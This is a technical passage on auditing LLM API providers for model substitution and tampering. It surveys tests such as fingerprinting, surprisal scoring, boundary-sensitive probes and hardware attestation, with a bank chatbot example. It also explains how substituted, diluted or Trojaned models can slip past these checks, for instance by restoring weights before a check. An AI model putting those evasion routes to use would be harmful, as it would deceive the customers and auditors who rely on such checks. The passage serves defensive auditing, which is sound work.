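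Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, each a single model offered by one provider, in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, and each test cost less than a dollar. The company Perplexity failed every test, and its version of one small Llama model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5-Turbo did. Quantization or a mistake in the settings could also explain the difference, so this doesn't prove a deliberate swap. Liang co-founded Together AI, which passed every test, but the paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

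When Cai and colleagues took 20 per cent of the answers from an INT8 copy and the rest from the original model, the test raised an alarm about 5 per cent of the time, which is how often it would flag an honest provider. A provider could therefore save money by answering a fifth of its requests with the INT8 copy, with little risk that this test would catch it.

### Audits from 2026

Substitution also seems to happen in practice, at least among unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers and tested 24 endpoints from three of them. Eleven endpoints failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers with those of known models. One endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini looked more like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The official versions of the two models scored within two percentage points of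 each other on a science benchmark, so that benchmark would have been a poor way to tell them apart. The researchers chose popular services, and their results are weak evidence about the other 14 or about official providers.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the methods on endpoints where they knew which model was running. Gao's test missed 18.7 per cent of the substitutions and the fingerprint test missed 5 per cent.

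Audits have since become very cheap. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to choose from a short list, for example to pick a number at random. Each model gives some answers more often than others, so 50 replies to each of five such questions form a recognisable pattern. In tests on 240 complete swaps between 16 models, the method had high detection rates with 250 requests, which cost an estimated 0.3 to 4.8 cents. However, changing the service's settings can also cause an alarm, and the customer can't tell from the result whether the model or the settings changed.

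*KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where a cheaper model often gives a different answer. It detected all 155 substitutions tested and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons without a substitution. Sixteen comparisons are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, as were the 13 clean models used to test Microsoft's scanner.

Partial substitution, which *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls dilution, is harder to catch because most answers are genuine. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write. The auditor runs that model and scores every answer from the service:

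$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

*s*ₜ is the surprisal of token *t* under the advertised model, which is higher for less likely tokens. *H*ₜ and *σ*ₜ² are the mean and variance of surprisal at that point under the same model. If an answer's total surprisal is 58, the expected total is 40, and the standard deviation of the total is 5, then *z* is 3.6.

If an honest provider uses an unusual temperature, all the answers shift in the same direction, towards looking more surprising or less. The method first finds the temperature that best cancels this shift, then counts the answers that still score above 3. With 200 requests, it detected a 10 per cent mixture at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent for each of 26 endpoints that the researchers considered honest. They also adapted Gao's test to tolerate the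 same range of honest settings, but it detected none of the 10 per cent mixtures on which they tried it.

The method still missed most mixtures when the provider mixed in an older Qwen model from the developer's own platform. Under ordinary user settings, it detected none of the 10 per cent mixtures and only 7 per cent of the 25 per cent mixtures. When the same older model came from another host, it detected 69 per cent of the 10 per cent mixtures. The way a provider runs a model can therefore affect detection as much as the choice of model. The method also needs the advertised model's weights, so it can't audit a closed model.

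### Test inputs close to a boundary

Some test inputs are much more sensitive to changes in the model than others. *TamperNN* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) looks for inputs near a classifier's decision boundaries, where two classes are almost equally likely. A small change to the weights moves the boundaries slightly, which can change the classifier's answers to these inputs but not to ordinary inputs.

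The owner records the original answers before deployment and later sends the same inputs to the deployed model. If each input has a probability *p* of changing its answer after tampering, and the inputs behave independently, the chance that *s* inputs reveal the tampering is:

$$c = 1 - (1-p)^s$$

In one experiment on a network that read handwritten digits, a Trojan changed the class assigned to about 5 per cent of ordinary test images and about 45 per cent of images made of random black and white pixels. Normal training does little to constrain the boundaries between classes for images so unlike the training data, so the attack had moved them further there. By the formula, ten ordinary images would reveal the tampering about 42 per cent of the time, and ten random ones more than 99 per cent of the time.

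None of these images had to contain the trigger, because planting the Trojan also had side effects on other inputs. An attack with smaller side effects might go undetected. Le Merrer and Trédan found that their method could miss a change that reduced accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points. An even smaller change caused no measurable loss of accuracy on their 10,000 ordinary test images.

The same two researchers later helped to adapt the idea to language models. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts that leave two tokens almost tied as the most likely next token, and set the temperature as low as possible. Suppose a change in the weights puts one token's score 0.01 ahead of the other's. At a temperature of 1, the model would choose the leader 50.2 per cent of the time, which is almost impossible to distinguish from an even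 split. At 0.001, it would choose the leader more than 99.99 per cent of the time.

The researchers monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public change log confirmed one of them, a redirect of requests from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. At the prices the researchers paid, hourly checks would cost an average of 52 cents a year per endpoint. The checks would be a good investment for the bank if it rents a model, but they would detect only changes made after the first recording. If the provider was already serving a substitute on the first day, the bank would record the substitute's answers as normal.

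### Fixed test messages for the Rasa bot

The bank can use the same idea with its Rasa bot. In the simplified DIET example with two-number vectors, "I can't find my card" scored 0.92 for `report_lost_card` and 0.25 for `check_balance`. Suppose a vaguer message, "problem with the money on my card", becomes the vector (0.5, 0.6). It scores 0.56 for `report_lost_card` and 0.53 for `check_balance`, so it lies close to the boundary between the two intents.

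If someone changes the first number in the `check_balance` vector from 0.1 to 0.2, the vague message's score for `check_balance` rises to 0.58, and its intent changes. The clear message's score for `check_balance` rises only to 0.34, so its intent stays the same. But if the bot converts the clear message's two scores to probabilities in the usual way, its confidence in `report_lost_card` falls from 66 to 64 per cent. Recording the confidence as well as the intent therefore makes even clear messages useful for detecting changes.

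When the bank approves a release, it could send the bot perhaps 200 messages, half of them near decision boundaries, and store the intent, confidence and reply for each. A program could resend the messages to the live bot every hour and compare the results with the stored ones, allowing for small rounding differences between processors, such as 0.001. It should test every worker process, since one may be running a different model. The bank has to record new results after every retraining, because legitimate retraining also changes the weights.

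Comparing the chatbot's replies with the stored ones would reveal a changed telephone number, even though every intent and confidence score would stay the same. A few complete test conversations would help reveal changes in the dialogue policy that testing messages one at a time might miss.

These tests would very probably catch a replacement of the whole model. If a substitute gives a different intent for only one message in 20, a hundred independent test messages have a 99.4 per cent chance of including at least one whose intent changes. The tests would not detect the Harrow Recovery Trojan if it was already in the approved model, because the model would give the recorded answers every hour.

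Sending more messages at random hardly helps. Suppose there are a million equally likely test messages and only one contains the trigger. The chance of finding it with 10,000 random tests is:

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.00995$$

The bank's chance of hitting the trigger is about 1 per cent. Raising it to 95 per cent would take about three million tests, and the bank would also have to notice that the answer was wrong. Real messages are not equally likely, and attackers prefer rare triggers, so trigger scanners search for suspicious phrases instead of sampling ordinary messages.

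### Asking the hardware what it loaded

Remote attestation replaces guesses based on answers with a signed report from the computer's hardware. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose memory the computer's owner can't read or alter. For a large language model, the provider needs this protection on both the main processor and the graphics processor. Cai and colleagues built such a service. The process works roughly like this:

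1. The hardware measures the software as it starts, which produces a hash.
2. The measured software checks the rest of the system, and the model-serving program computes the hash of the weights it loads.
3. The hardware signs a report that covers these measurements.
4. The customer checks the signature and compares the measurements with the expected software and weights.
5. The customer also checks that their encrypted connection ends inside the protected program. Otherwise, the provider could show a genuine report and send the messages to another model.

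The protection slowed the server only slightly when it was busy. With 64 simultaneous requests to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the server produced 943 tokens a second instead of 971, a loss of less than 3 per cent. With a single request, the loss was 15 per cent.

Attestation would expose the quantized copies and mixtures that text-based tests missed, as long as the report covers every program and model that could answer. But according to *FlashProve-Next* (2026), the customer then has to trust the chip maker's root keys and firmware, and the hardware's resistance to side channels (leaks through, for example, timing or power use). Attestation also requires particular graphics processors.

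The customer must also trust the serving program, because the hardware doesn't identify a language model by itself. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a server whose source code is public, so that customers can confirm it calculates the hash of the weights correctly. If the code were secret, the program could report the right hash and then answer using other weights.

The bank can compare the reported hash with the publisher's if the model is open, but if the model is closed, the bank can only confirm that the provider is using the same weights as before. The report, like a signature, can't show that the weights are harmless.

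Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to trust the chip maker, but they are still slow. *FlashProve-Next* cites an earlier system whose proving time per graphics processor was 71 to 93 times as long as a fast server takes to read the prompt.

### Changes after loading

A report made when the model loads doesn't cover later changes to the weights in memory. An attacker who controls the serving program, or a hardware fault, could change the weights while the file on disk stays correct. A trusted execution environment can keep the computer's owner out of protected memory, but it can't correct a flaw in the program running inside it.

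A program with direct access to the model's memory can hash the weights again and compare the result with a recorded value. An attacker who controls the whole server could falsify the result, so the checking program must also be protected. *AttestLLM* (2025) describes such a system for models that run on users' devices. While the model generates text, protected hardware repeatedly checks a few randomly chosen layers, which takes less time than checking the whole model.

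If an attacker has changed one of 32 layers and each check covers four, the change has an 87.5 per cent chance of escaping one check but only about a 7 per cent chance of escaping 20. This assumes that the change remains in place throughout. An attacker who can restore the original weights before each check could escape them all, so the checks have to come at times the attacker can't predict or leave too little time to restore them.
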